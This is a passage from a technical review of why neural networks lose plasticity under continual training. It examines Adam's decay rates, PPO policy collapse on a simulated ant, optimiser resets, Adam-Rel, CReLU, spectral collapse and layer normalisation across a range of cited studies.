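Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, put the comparison into a theorem. They assume that the best possible weights keep moving and ask how closely an optimiser can follow them. For both optimisers they prove upper bounds on the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones. Once the effects of the starting point have faded, and leaving out constants, logarithms and minor terms, the bounds are:

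SGD: Δ²/(μ²α²) + dσ²α/μ

Adam: Δ²/(μ²α²) + β1²L²R²/(μ²ε²) + dσ²(1 − β1)/(μ²ε²(1 + β1)) + (1 − β2)(L²R² + dσ²)²/(μ²ε⁴)

Here Δ is the furthest the best weights can move in one update, σ is the amount of noise in the gradients, and d is the number of weights. L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, R is the width of the region that contains the weights, and μ measures how strongly the gradient pulls towards the best weights. For Adam, μ is measured using the gradient after Adam rescales it.

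Both bounds begin with the same penalty for a moving target, but Adam's has three more terms. The first, which contains β1², comes from out-of-date gradients in m. The second comes from gradient noise, which a larger β1 reduces by averaging. Its factor, (1 − β1)/(1 + β1), is about 0.05 at β1 = 0.9. The third comes from random fluctuations in v. Sahu and colleagues conclude that SGD can do better when the target moves quickly and gradients are fairly clean, while Adam can do better when the target moves slowly and gradients are noisy.

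Their simulations agree with this. They ran both optimisers on four problems in which the target followed a random walk: least squares, a small neural network learning to imitate another, phase retrieval (recovering a signal from squared measurements) and matrix factorisation. SGD did better when the target moved fast and there was little noise, and Adam did better when the target moved slowly and there was a lot of noise.

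The theorem is less useful for choosing Adam's settings. It requires α to be at most με²/(4L²), and with the default ε of 10⁻⁸, ε² is 10⁻¹⁶. Practical training uses much larger steps, and such a small ε also makes the terms with ε² and ε⁴ in the denominator very large. The formulas suggest why a larger ε might stabilise Adam, but they don't predict how well standard Adam will perform. They are also only upper bounds, so a smaller bound for SGD does not prove that its error is smaller than Adam's.

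The theorem also doesn't explain why equal rates might help, because it has separate terms for β1 and β2 but none for the difference between them. Lowering β2 from 0.999 to 0.99 makes the long-run term for v ten times larger, although it also makes old information fade sooner. The bound is too coarse to capture the burst of long steps in the worked example.

An optimiser may also lag behind a moving target without lasting harm to the network's plasticity. In Online Permuted MNIST, the target stays fixed within each task and gradients are noisy. These conditions look fairly favourable to Adam under the theorem, yet it did much worse than SGD. Slow tracking is therefore unlikely to be the main reason, and lasting damage to the network fits the result better.

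### What happens when two networks swap second-moment estimates

The optimiser's state and the network's weights develop together, so it is hard to tell which slows later learning. Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, separated the two effects by transplanting Adam's averages from one network to another. They trained small networks to reconstruct two related signals, A and B, through a layer of only two units, so that the signals competed for space in that layer.

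Two training histories made a network favour the same signal, say A. In one, the network always received a clearer version of A than of B. In the other, errors on A counted for more, and the clearer signal varied from batch to batch. The two resulting networks had about the same reconstruction accuracy on each signal, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them.

The team then gave both networks the same ten updates in favour of B. They measured the change with an index of relative accuracy that runs from −1 to 1. Networks with the first history shifted further towards B, by an average of 0.197 over 40 pairs. When they swapped the second-moment estimates but left the weights alone, the difference reversed to −0.127. Swapping the average gradients barely changed the difference.

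This shows directly that v can determine how quickly a network adapts. The network that adapted faster had smaller values of v on average, so it took longer steps. When Takahashi and colleagues made all the networks take steps of equal length, the difference shrank by 84%. Exchanging v in the first layer alone cut the difference from 0.191 to 0.012.

The effect was largest after 10 to 20 updates and close to zero by update 500. The weights also mattered, since a smaller difference between the networks appeared by about update 50 after a full reset of Adam or with SGD. With β2 = 0.9, exchanging v no longer reversed the difference, which makes sense if v then retains less information from the previous task.

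The experiment shows that an inherited v can change the first steps after a switch. It does not show that an out-of-date v causes lasting loss of plasticity, because the networks had a 32-unit hidden layer and went through a single change of priorities. For the altered steps to cause permanent harm, something else has to prevent recovery, as happens when a ReLU unit dies.

### Plasticity loss without Adam

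Lyle and colleagues tested whether plain SGD damages a network in ways that random changes to its weights do not. They trained one network with SGD on a small reinforcement learning problem with changing targets. A second network started from the same weights and took random steps of the same length. They then examined the loss surface for a new task, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights.

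The loss surface became more sharply curved for both networks, but curvature in the sharpest directions grew much faster with SGD. With SGD, but not with random steps, gradients from different examples also began to conflict, so that learning one example undid progress on another. Gradient descent can therefore move a network into a region where new tasks are harder to learn, even without Adam's averages.

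Other researchers have looked for directions in which the loss surface has become flat by studying the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature in one direction, and a value near zero means that the surface is almost flat there. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many directions still had substantial curvature at the start of each new task. The number fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed fairly constant when they did not. This held for permuted MNIST, MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels, and Continual ImageNet.

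They also found counterexamples to the rival explanations. With leaky ReLU units, a network lost plasticity while its updates were growing, so shrinking updates could not be the cause. A network with tanh units kept a low error over the same tasks even though the rank of its features fell. In a linear network, the weights grew throughout training without any loss of plasticity.

Every network in those experiments used Adam with default settings, and some lost plasticity while the linear one did not. Mismatched averages therefore cannot be enough to cause the loss on their own, and the network's nonlinear units must play a part. But because Lewandowski and colleagues used only Adam, we cannot tell from their results how much curvature SGD would have preserved. They also say that they do not know what makes networks lose curvature.

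Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, explain why flat directions slow learning. They analyse a simplified network that responds linearly to changes in its weights. In this network the error splits into independent parts, each with its own eigenvalue λ. After K steps of gradient descent with step size α, the share of each part that remains is

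(1 − αλ)ᴷ

With a step size of α = 0.01 and K = 3,000 steps, a part of the error with eigenvalue λ = 0.23 shrinks to about 0.1% of its original size, while a part with λ = 0.0023 only shrinks to 93%. If most of the error on a new task lies in parts with small eigenvalues, the network cannot learn the task in the time available, even though it could represent the solution.

Prakash and colleagues call the loss of useful eigenvalues "spectral collapse". On Continual ImageNet, a conventionally trained network had many directions with substantial curvature at the start of task 50 but only a few by task 300. For permuted MNIST, they prove that reordering the pixels doesn't change the relevant geometry in an infinitely wide version of their simplified network, so the damage must come from earlier training.

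The team then combined L2 regularisation with a penalty for low effective rank in the features. The combination preserved plasticity on permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet, CIFAR-100 with a growing number of classes, and a simulated ant on changing ground. The rank penalty alone failed on all four. L2 regularisation alone failed on Continual ImageNet, where Dohare and colleagues had found it sufficient, so whether it works probably depends on details of the set-up.

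Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, list out-of-date optimiser averages as one known cause of plasticity loss, alongside inactive units and a shrinking effective learning rate. They add another cause, which is that the singular values of a weight matrix become very uneven as training continues. Gradients passing back through the matrix then shrink in the directions with small singular values, so little of the gradient reaches earlier layers. To test this without training on earlier tasks, they gave new networks uneven weight matrices and trained them on a fixed set of MNIST images. The fewer large singular values the matrices had, the longer the networks took to fit the images.

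### Is Adam a cause or an accelerant?

In general, Adam is better described as speeding up loss of plasticity than as causing it, because networks trained with plain SGD also lose plasticity, and the analysis by Prakash and colleagues requires only gradient descent. In the random-label test, however, Adam's default settings did cause training to collapse, since it was stable with other settings.

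The two explanations are compatible. The mismatch between Adam's averages cannot explain the decline with SGD, but loss of curvature does not by itself explain why Adam does worse. Adam might even be expected to cope better, since it lengthens steps for weights whose gradients have long been small. A plausible link is that long steps kill units, which then no longer contribute useful directions for learning. Adam would then cause the same collapse as SGD, but faster.

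On Online Permuted MNIST, this account fits the early rise in dead units, the early drop in effective rank and the similar average weight size. It fits less well with the fact that dead units level off near 60%, because the mismatch can recur at every task change. Perhaps the surviving units are harder to kill, or gradients jump less once the network no longer learns each task well.

The way researchers score the tasks could also make Adam look worse. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that average accuracy over a task can fall just because the network makes more errors at the start, even if it finishes equally well. Long steps at each task change could lower the average in this way without doing lasting damage. But a disturbance of constant size would lower every task's score by a similar amount, so it would not produce a steep decline. The dead units are also evidence of lasting damage.

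Comparing SGD, standard Adam and Adam with equal decay rates on Online Permuted MNIST would test this explanation. If equal rates brought Adam close to SGD, the mismatch between its usual decay rates would explain most of its extra plasticity loss. If Adam still did much worse, the main cause would have to be something else, perhaps its difficulty with large weights. Measuring curvature at the start of each task in the same runs would show whether standard Adam loses useful directions sooner.

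## What happens to Adam in long reinforcement learning runs?

Dohare and colleagues found that in long runs of PPO, simulated robots trained with standard Adam can learn well at first and then lose almost everything they have gained, even if their environment never changes. Setting both of Adam's decay rates to 0.99 reduced the decline but did not stop it. Other changes to Adam have had mixed results, and some agents lose plasticity in ways that Adam's settings do not explain.

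### How a long step can defeat PPO's safeguard

PPO trains a policy, a network that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes over that batch with Adam, and then collects a new one. In the preprint version of the robot experiments, each batch held 4,096 time steps. PPO made ten passes over each batch, with one Adam update for every 128 steps, for a total of 320 updates per batch.

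If the policy changes too much during these updates, the batch no longer reflects how the agent behaves. PPO therefore tracks r, an action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch, and maximises the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A)

Here A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2 for the common choice c = 0.2. If the probability of a good action rises from 0.5 to 0.6, r reaches 1.2 and that action stops contributing to the gradient.

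Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that clipping removes the gradient only once r is already outside the range. One long step can therefore carry the policy far past the limit, and Adam keeps moving the weights afterwards because it averages past gradients. This makes the long steps that Adam can take when gradients suddenly grow especially risky in PPO.

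Practitioners partly guard against this. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) note in *Adam on Local Time* that reinforcement learning code commonly sets Adam's ε to 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁸ and limits the overall size of the gradient. The original PPO paper does not mention the larger ε.

### A simulated ant on changing ground

Dohare and colleagues trained an ant-like robot to walk forwards by controlling the torque at its eight joints. At each time step it earned a reward for forward movement and a fixed reward of 1, minus penalties for large actions and strong contact forces. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps but ended early if the ant jumped too high. The policy and the value function had separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

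Every 2 million steps, the team changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2. The ant had to relearn its gait each time to walk as fast as possible. The results are averages over 100 runs.

With standard Adam, PPO did well until the first change in friction and then kept getting worse. PPO with tuned Adam did much better. Its performance fell at each change and then recovered as the ant adapted, but after the first two changes it also got much worse over time.

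The team also measured how far the weights moved in each update cycle and recorded the largest movement in every million time steps. These movements were consistently very large with standard Adam and much smaller with tuned Adam. This supports the explanation based on mismatched decay rates, because equal rates should prevent Adam's longest steps. The measurements don't show whether those steps came right before the falls in performance.

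### Collapse on unchanging ground

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues held friction at an intermediate value for 50 million steps and averaged the results of 30 runs. PPO with standard Adam improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, as it had when friction changed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

Researchers typically stop these experiments at about 3 million steps, roughly when the ant's performance peaked, so a run of the usual length would have shown a successful agent and no sign of a problem. Standard PPO also deteriorated substantially on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, in experiments where some runs continued for up to 100 million steps.

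The networks changed much as they did in the image experiments. With standard Adam, most units became dormant and the stable rank dropped markedly. The weights grew steadily with both standard and tuned Adam, so tuned Adam cannot have helped by keeping them small. Its smaller bursts of movement are a better explanation.

Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity. The ant lost a good policy, which is forgetting, and then failed to learn one again, which is loss of plasticity. A network that had only forgotten should have been able to recover, since a new network learns to walk within a few million steps.

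A lack of useful data may also explain the failure to relearn. An ant that fails in every episode collects little data about walking, so even a healthy network might learn slowly from its experience. The team acknowledges that, in reinforcement learning, an agent's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to gather useful data. The dormant units suggest damage to the network, but training a fresh network on the failing ant's data would test this more directly.

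Resetting the whole network is a poor solution here. PPO keeps little past experience to relearn from, so a reset agent must start from scratch. Agents with large stores of past experience can recover more easily.

### What L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation added

Dohare and colleagues combined tuned Adam with L2 regularisation, and then with both L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation. The table compares the four versions of PPO on the ant.

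| Version of PPO | Friction changes | Friction fixed | Average weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | fails after the first change | improves, then collapses | keeps growing |
| Tuned Adam | much better, but still declines | similar to changing friction | keeps growing |
| Tuned Adam with L2 | largely keeps its plasticity | much less decline | becomes very small |
| Tuned Adam with L2 and continual backpropagation | little or no loss of plasticity | keeps improving | almost constant |

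L2 regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, prevented the decline only at a fairly high strength (a weight decay of 0.001). Performance still fell a lot when the regularisation was weaker, and was low throughout when it was stronger.

Even at 0.001, the agent got stuck with a mediocre policy. The team attributes this to very small weights, which kept the agent from committing to good behaviour. A network with small weights can change its output only slightly from one situation to the next, but walking well requires clearly different actions at different points in each stride. The setting that protected the network's ability to learn also limited which policies it could learn. On Walker, performance declined somewhat even with L2 regularisation.

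Continual backpropagation made it possible to use a tenth of that weight decay, 0.0001. Each new unit could not be replaced for its first 10,000 updates. Once units passed that age, the replacement rate, also 0.0001 per update, meant reinitialising about one unit every 39 updates in a layer of 256. This combination prevented the decline on all three robots, and the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

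Continual backpropagation still needed tuning because its performance was sensitive to the replacement rate and, without L2 regularisation, highly sensitive to its settings in general. It also required a change to Adam, because Adam's running averages and step count still reflect the old weights after a unit is replaced.

Two related methods did less well on the ant. Shrink and perturb did not markedly improve on L2 regularisation alone. ReDo uses a different rule to choose which units to reinitialise. Combined with L2 regularisation, it did much better than standard PPO, but its performance still declined and was worse than that of L2 regularisation alone. The team calls the ReDo comparison preliminary.

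The comparison shows that equal decay rates were not enough on their own. Because every version except standard PPO used tuned Adam, it does not show whether L2 regularisation or continual backpropagation would have worked as well with standard Adam.

### Policy collapse in other experiments

Dohare, Lan and Mahmood had already studied this kind of decline in a 2023 workshop paper, *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. According to Ellis and colleagues, the paper examined agents trained for longer than their algorithms were tuned for and proposed equal decay rates as a remedy.

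*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced the collapse with a different, widely used implementation of PPO. Performance with Adam gradually fell on several simulated robot tasks but not on others, so using Adam in long PPO runs risks policy collapse but does not always cause it.

The same study prevented the collapse by limiting the size of each weight. With Adam alone, the policy changed more and more from one batch to the next, but with the limit these changes stayed small and performance kept improving.

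In a network without normalisation, large weights can make the policy change faster, because a change in one layer is multiplied by the weights of the layers after it. If the output is w₂·w₁·x, adding 0.001 to w₁ changes the output by 0.001·w₂·x, which is ten times as much when w₂ is 10 as when it is 1. A step of fixed size is also a smaller fraction of a large weight, so large weights may make individual layers slow to change and the policy as a whole unstable.

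Equal decay rates have also failed in a much smaller experiment. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a PPO agent learned to drive a simulated car and reached an average score of about 800 within 400,000 steps, but its performance suddenly became unstable after 600,000. With both decay rates at 0.99, the agent reached a score of 700 in under 100,000 steps, then also collapsed quickly. The researchers suspected that the decay rates needed further tuning. This is weak evidence about equal rates in general, but it shows that setting both to 0.99 is not safe for every task.

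### Resetting Adam when the objective changes

Another way to deal with out-of-date averages is to delete them. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) tested this on agents that learn the value of each action. Such an agent calculates its training targets with a frozen copy of its own network, called the target network. It updates the copy every K training updates (K is often 8,000), and each new copy gives the agent a different objective.

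Standard practice is to carry Adam's state across these changes. Asadi and colleagues instead used this procedure:

1. Copy the current weights into the target network.
2. Set m, v and Adam's step count to zero.
3. Make K updates towards the new targets, then return to the first step.

Starting from zero does no harm in itself, because Adam's bias correction then works as it does at the start of training.

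The researchers tested resets with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, on 12 Atari games with ten runs each. Resets usually improved the score at K = 8,000. At the other values of K they tried, resets raised the median score across the games in every case except K = 1. With resets at K = 1, Adam never builds up an average, so every weight moves by about α at each update and only the sign of its gradient matters. Resets also raised the mean and median scores in a larger test on 55 games, although the agent with resets used K = 1,000 and the standard agent used 8,000.

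They also measured the cosine similarity between Adam's average gradient and the current gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.39 just before a change of target network and −0.002 just after, so the average gradient was no guide to the new objective.

Even so, resetting only the average gradient did not help, while resetting only the second-moment estimate did. Resetting both worked best. This makes sense with Adam's default decay rates, because the second-moment estimate stays out of date for much more of the 8,000 updates than the average gradient does.

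Out-of-date averages probably do not account for the whole benefit of resetting Adam. Resetting it at random times, on average once per objective, also gave some benefit. So did resetting RMSProp, an older optimiser that keeps only the average of squared gradients. In these experiments, that average covered about ten updates, so old information should have disappeared almost immediately even without a reset.

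The method also depends on clear moments to reset Adam. In simulated robot control, Asadi and colleagues used an algorithm that blends new weights into its target network after every update, which gives no clear moment to reset. They reset Adam every 5,000 steps and found only a small benefit.

### Restarting only Adam's step count

Ellis and colleagues thought that a full reset discards too much useful information. Their method, Adam-Rel, resets only the step count t, which Adam uses for bias correction. For PPO, it works as follows:

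1. Collect a new batch with the current policy.
2. Set t to zero, but keep m and v.
3. Make all the updates on this batch, adding 1 to t each time.

Ellis and colleagues attribute Adam's long steps to the loss of bias correction, whereas the other diagnosis attributes them to mismatched decay rates. The decay rates are just as mismatched at the start of training, but bias correction prevents a long step then. The correction has faded by the time the objective changes, because Adam never restarts its count of updates. Ellis and colleagues therefore leave β1 and β2 unequal and restore the correction.

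Restarting t multiplies the step that Adam would otherwise take by

√(1 − β2ᵗ) / (1 − β1ᵗ)

With the default rates, this factor is 0.32 at the first update. It falls to 0.15 after 12 updates, then rises to 0.31 after 100 and 0.80 after 1,000. If the gradient suddenly grows a hundredfold, standard Adam's step peaks at 6.6α, but Adam-Rel's stays very close to α. If the gradient does not change, Adam-Rel takes much shorter steps than Adam for a while.

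The second case is probably more common. Ellis and colleagues recorded gradients while PPO trained on Craftax-Classic, a fast version of a survival game. When the agent moved to a new batch, the overall size of the gradient rose by about 29% on average with Adam and 45% with Adam-Rel, then soon fell. Even a permanent 29% rise would lengthen standard Adam's steps by at most about 27%. Ordinary changes of batch therefore do not cause the several-fold overshoot that motivated Adam-Rel, though averages can hide rare large jumps.

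Adam-Rel nevertheless did well:

- With DQN on ten Atari games, it reached 65.7% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. Adam reached 28.8%.
- With PPO on 55 Atari games, it beat Adam on 33. At the 75th percentile of scores, it reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for Adam.
- With PPO on Craftax-Classic, it was better than Adam on every measure, including the two hardest achievements, collecting diamonds and eating a plant. These runs lasted for a billion steps.

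Ellis and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit comes from steps shrinking within each batch, much as they do under an ordinary learning-rate decay schedule. Their settings support this. PPO made only 16 updates per batch, so with steady gradients the factor stayed between 0.15 and 0.32. On Atari they used α = 0.002 for Adam-Rel and 0.00025 for Adam. Adam-Rel's steps would then have shrunk from about 0.0006 to 0.0003 within a batch, remaining slightly larger than Adam's even at the end. The improvement probably did not come just from taking smaller steps.

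In the PPO comparison, Adam-Rel also used a different limit on the gradient and a different setting for estimating how good each action was. These choices came from tuning, which is reasonable, but they may explain some of the improvement.

### Why the repairs give conflicting results

Ellis and colleagues found that fully resetting Adam's state worked worse than not resetting it. DQN scored 23.5% on ten Atari games with full resets and 28.8% without. PPO did much worse when everything was reset at each new batch, because the 16 updates between resets are too few to rebuild a useful average.

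The DQN result is harder to explain because it conflicts with that of Asadi and colleagues. Ellis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 12 games from the earlier study, and full resets again did worse than ordinary Adam. Their scores with resets were broadly similar to those in the earlier study, but their scores with ordinary Adam were much better. They also trained for 40 million frames instead of 120 million and used different game settings. The benefit of a full reset may therefore depend on how well ordinary Adam has been tuned.

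Ellis and colleagues conclude that old averages do not contaminate learning, because keeping them worked better than deleting them. I don't think this follows. Adam-Rel shortens the steps most during the first few dozen updates, when the average gradient still contains much of the old direction, so it could reduce the harm from old information without deleting it.

They also tested equal decay rates, which did not improve on standard Adam with PPO on either Atari or Craftax-Classic. The Atari result comes from three runs per game, compared with ten for the other methods. If gradients usually grow by less than a third when the batch changes, equal rates have few long steps to prevent, which could explain why they made little difference.

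This doesn't contradict the ant results, which tested whether the agent would eventually collapse. Ellis and colleagues trained for standard lengths of time and say that they were not studying policy collapse. Their Atari runs had about 156,000 Adam updates each. In the ant experiments, performance peaked after about 230,000 updates and a full run had 3.9 million, assuming the final experiments used the same batch settings as the preprint. The Craftax-Classic runs had about 490,000 updates, which is past the ant's peak, but the task was different and the batches were much larger.

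Equal decay rates are therefore best seen as protection against rare, very large steps in long runs, since there is little evidence that they improve learning otherwise. These studies don't show that SGD would be better for reinforcement learning. Asadi and colleagues describe plain SGD as ineffective there, and the PPO experiments on the ant compared only versions of Adam.

### Plasticity loss in a sequence of Atari games

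Changing the network can restore plasticity without any change to the optimiser. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow on a repeating sequence of five or ten Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and kept its weights and store of recent experience when it moved to the next. Some experiments ran for 50 days and 2 billion interactions.

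In most games, Rainbow did well on its first visit and much worse on later ones. In some, it eventually stopped improving at all. Its performance fell below a baseline that repeated the learning curve from each game's first visit, which is roughly what an agent would achieve if it started afresh every time.

On the network's tenth visit to one game, Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first. In a network that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights still changed 75% as much. The loss remained high in the network that switched games, so it still had plenty to learn. But fewer than 1% of the units in its later layers produced a non-zero output, and the gradients had almost disappeared.

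Adam's division by √v cannot help a weight whose gradient stays at exactly zero, and ε limits how much the division can enlarge tiny gradients. Asadi and colleagues used a version of Rainbow with ε set to 0.00015, so gradients much smaller than this would produce only small steps.

Abbas and colleagues replaced ReLU with concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, which turns each input x into two outputs:

CReLU(x) = [ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)]

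An input of 3 gives 3 and 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 and 3. One of the two outputs is active unless the input is zero. With no other settings changed, the agent's performance stayed the same or improved on successive visits to all five games. A version with fewer weights than the original network also kept its plasticity, so the benefit did not come from greater size.

With CReLU, the agent still forgot each game, but it could now relearn the game when it came up again. This result separates forgetting from loss of plasticity more clearly than the ant's collapse does.

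The experiment shows that an optimiser's effect depends on the network it trains, but it does not show that Adam was harmless. Adam's large steps might have helped to make the ReLU units inactive, and CReLU would have protected the network whatever the cause. The researchers ran only five repetitions and did not compare optimisers.

The amount of change mattered too. When the agent switched between versions of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout but not in Freeway or Space Invaders.

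### When PPO's own features stop it from recovering

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) found that when PPO's internal features lose rank, its clipping fails to keep the policy close to the previous one, and that the agent cannot recover from the resulting collapse.

Clipping fails to stop the policy from changing too far because it acts on each example separately, while all the examples share one network. Suppose the network represents two situations with almost identical features. In the first, the probability of an action can still rise. In the second, it has already reached the clipping limit, so that example no longer contributes to the gradient. Because the features are so similar, an update that raises the probability in the first situation will also raise it past the limit in the second.

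Poor features and large policy changes can therefore make each other worse. Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem with Proximal Feature Optimization, which penalises large changes to the features during PPO's updates. Equal decay rates might delay this collapse by preventing a sudden large change, but they do not stop features from becoming alike. This may be one reason the ant's performance still declined with tuned Adam.

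### Plateaus that are not loss of plasticity

An agent can also stop improving while its network can still learn. Beukman and colleagues studied plateaus in which PPO changes its policy too much from one batch to the next. Each batch is a limited sample, so it gives a noisy estimate of how to improve. If the policy moves too far on each estimate, it jumps around a good solution without settling, as SGD does when its step size is too large.

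A test of this used a task with 512 simulated robot bodies and a variant of PPO that can hold the policy closer to an older version of itself. After an agent had reached a plateau, this restraint was strengthened without resetting the network. The agent immediately began to learn again and eventually did as well as one trained with the stronger restraint from the start. A network that had lost its plasticity should not have been able to do this.

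Changing Adam's learning rate could not make up for a restraint that was too weak. Roughly the same learning rate worked best at every strength of restraint, which suggests that the size of Adam's steps and the total change in policy per batch are separate problems.

The main remedy was to run more copies of the environment in parallel, which gives PPO more data per batch and so reduces noise. The learning rate and the number of examples per update stayed the same, so each batch allowed more updates, and PPO held the policy close to an older version of itself for longer. With more than a million copies, an agent in Kinetix, a varied set of two-dimensional physics tasks, kept improving for a trillion steps, while standard configurations stopped improving before 10 billion.

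PPO can therefore keep learning through a very large amount of experience. With a million environments, however, each batch is so large that a trillion steps involve far fewer policy changes than they would in the ant experiments. The ant's performance also collapsed instead of levelling off, and most of its units became dormant, so its decline was probably a different problem. For an agent that has only stalled, an easy first test is to tighten PPO's limit on how far each update changes the policy, because if learning resumes at once, the network had not lost its plasticity.

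## When does normalisation preserve plasticity, and when does it reduce it?

Online normalisation performed worse than plain SGD by the end of Online Permuted MNIST, but in other studies layer normalisation is one of the more reliable protections against loss of plasticity. Two opposing effects of normalisation can explain both results. From the start, it keeps the signals inside a network in a range where units can respond. Over a long run, however, it also lets the weights grow until ordinary updates hardly change what the network computes. Limiting the size of the weights removes much of this harm, although two studies from 2026 found that normalised networks can also lose plasticity in other ways.

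### Evidence that layer normalisation helps

Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared several methods for protecting plasticity on small reinforcement learning problems made from image datasets. In the simplest problem, the agent saw an image, chose one of ten actions and earned a reward if the action matched the image's label. To measure plasticity, they paused training at intervals, copied the network and gave the copy 2,000 updates to fit new random targets. If later copies ended with a higher loss than early ones, the network had lost plasticity.

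Layer normalisation was among the methods that helped most to preserve plasticity. Resetting the last layer and predicting a distribution over possible values instead of a single number also helped. Weight decay and shrink-and-perturb did not. In convolutional networks, layer normalisation also stopped the loss surface from becoming more sharply curved.

The team then added layer normalisation to double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and ran it three times on each of 57 Atari games. Scores improved across the benchmark without any retuning. The team says it cannot definitively attribute the gains to better plasticity, and other causes are plausible. Klein and colleagues report that normalising features makes agents less likely to overestimate future rewards, and that layer normalisation with weight decay stabilises a classic small problem on which value learning otherwise diverges. Game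 scores are therefore weaker evidence about plasticity than tests on new targets.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested combinations of methods in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* and found that layer normalisation with L2 regularisation prevented most loss of plasticity in all their classification problems. No other method they tested did consistently better. They trained three kinds of network, including an 18-layer residual network, on 20 tasks made from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each task lasted 75,000 updates, and accuracy tended to rise from one task to the next. In a longer test, fully connected networks memorised 200 successive sets of random labels, with 200,000 updates for each set, and were still close to 100% accuracy at the end.

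Combining layer normalisation with L2 regularisation also helped when the data changed more naturally. The team trained networks on wildlife photographs from one camera location at a time, switching locations every 2,000 updates. Networks with both methods reached a lower loss on later locations than networks without them.

Lee, Cho and colleagues found a more limited benefit in *PLASTIC* (NeurIPS 2023). They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. In one test, they split the images into 100 parts and added a part every 500 updates. In the other, they kept the same images but reassigned the class labels every 500 updates, so all the cats might move from class 3 to class 4. Over 30 runs, layer normalisation helped a lot when new images arrived but only slightly when labels changed.

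Their reinforcement learning results were just as uneven. On 26 Atari games with only 100,000 interactions each, layer normalisation raised the average of the middle half of scores from 0.258 to 0.259, where 1 is human performance. On 11 simulated control tasks, it raised this average from 213 to 412. A method that combined layer normalisation with three others reached 0.421 on the Atari games and 565 on the control tasks, so layer normalisation probably addresses only some of the ways an agent loses plasticity.

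The small benefit with changing labels seems to conflict with *Disentangling the Causes*, where normalisation clearly helped networks that memorised random labels. The optimiser may explain part of the difference. *Disentangling the Causes* used Adam, whose large steps after a task change can disable many units. Lee and colleagues used SGD, so normalisation may have had less damage to prevent. Their tasks were also 150 times shorter. Neither study tested these explanations.

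### How normalisation protects units

When the labels suddenly change, a network that has memorised the old ones makes confident but wrong predictions. In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues found that the network first becomes less confident, mostly by shrinking the outputs of its hidden units. For many ReLU units, the gradient therefore pushes the total input down on every image at once. If Adam's second-moment estimate is out of date, the steps are also very large, and a unit can die within a few updates.

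Layer normalisation cancels any shift that the units in a layer share. Suppose three ReLU units have inputs of 2, 0 and −2, and an update lowers all three by 5. Without normalisation, the inputs become −3, −5 and −7, and all three units output zero. Layer normalisation subtracts the new mean of −5 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same normalised values as before the update.

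It can also help a dead unit to recover. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, show this with a simplified form of normalisation that divides a layer's inputs h by their overall length ‖h‖. The output of an active unit j then depends on the input of every other unit i:

change in output j per unit change in hᵢ = −hᵢhⱼ / ‖h‖³

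Normalisation can give a dead ReLU unit a gradient, but only if it comes before the ReLU. For example, if two units have inputs of 3 and −4, the vector of inputs has length 5. Dividing by this length gives 0.6 and −0.8, so the second unit outputs zero. Raising its input from −4 to −3 still doesn't activate it, but the length falls to about 4.24 and the first unit's output rises from 0.6 to 0.71. The loss therefore depends on the dead unit's input, and its incoming weights receive a gradient. If normalisation comes after the ReLU, the dead unit contributes nothing to the length and its weights get no gradient.

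The gradient that reaches a dead unit this way is usually very small. Adam enlarges small gradients, so it can still move the unit's weights far enough to reactivate it, whereas SGD would hardly move them. In a simple simulation, Lyle and colleagues found that normalisation only slowed the build-up of dead units under gradient descent. With steps of fixed size, which imitate Adam and similar optimisers, normalisation stopped the steady increase. Adam may therefore be less harmful in a network with layer normalisation than in one without it.

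When Lyle and colleagues tested rescaling and mean subtraction separately, rescaling accounted for most of the benefit, although the proportions varied with the network, the data and the type of normalisation. Moving the centre of the normalised range by 1 in either direction often did no harm. They suggest that keeping the range stable matters more than exactly where it lies.

Layer normalisation does not prevent every loss of plasticity. The same team trained networks on random numerical targets with a constant added, such as 32, and then gave them new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned afterwards. The networks had represented the constant with one dominant direction of their features rather than with the output layer's bias, which left the other directions relatively weak. Layer normalisation reduced this effect but did not remove it. This matters in reinforcement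 learning because predicted rewards usually rise as an agent improves.

### Why updates weaken as the weights grow

Let w be the weights that feed a normalised layer and L the loss. Multiplying w by any positive number c multiplies the layer's inputs by c, and normalisation then divides c out again. So

L(c·w) = L(w)

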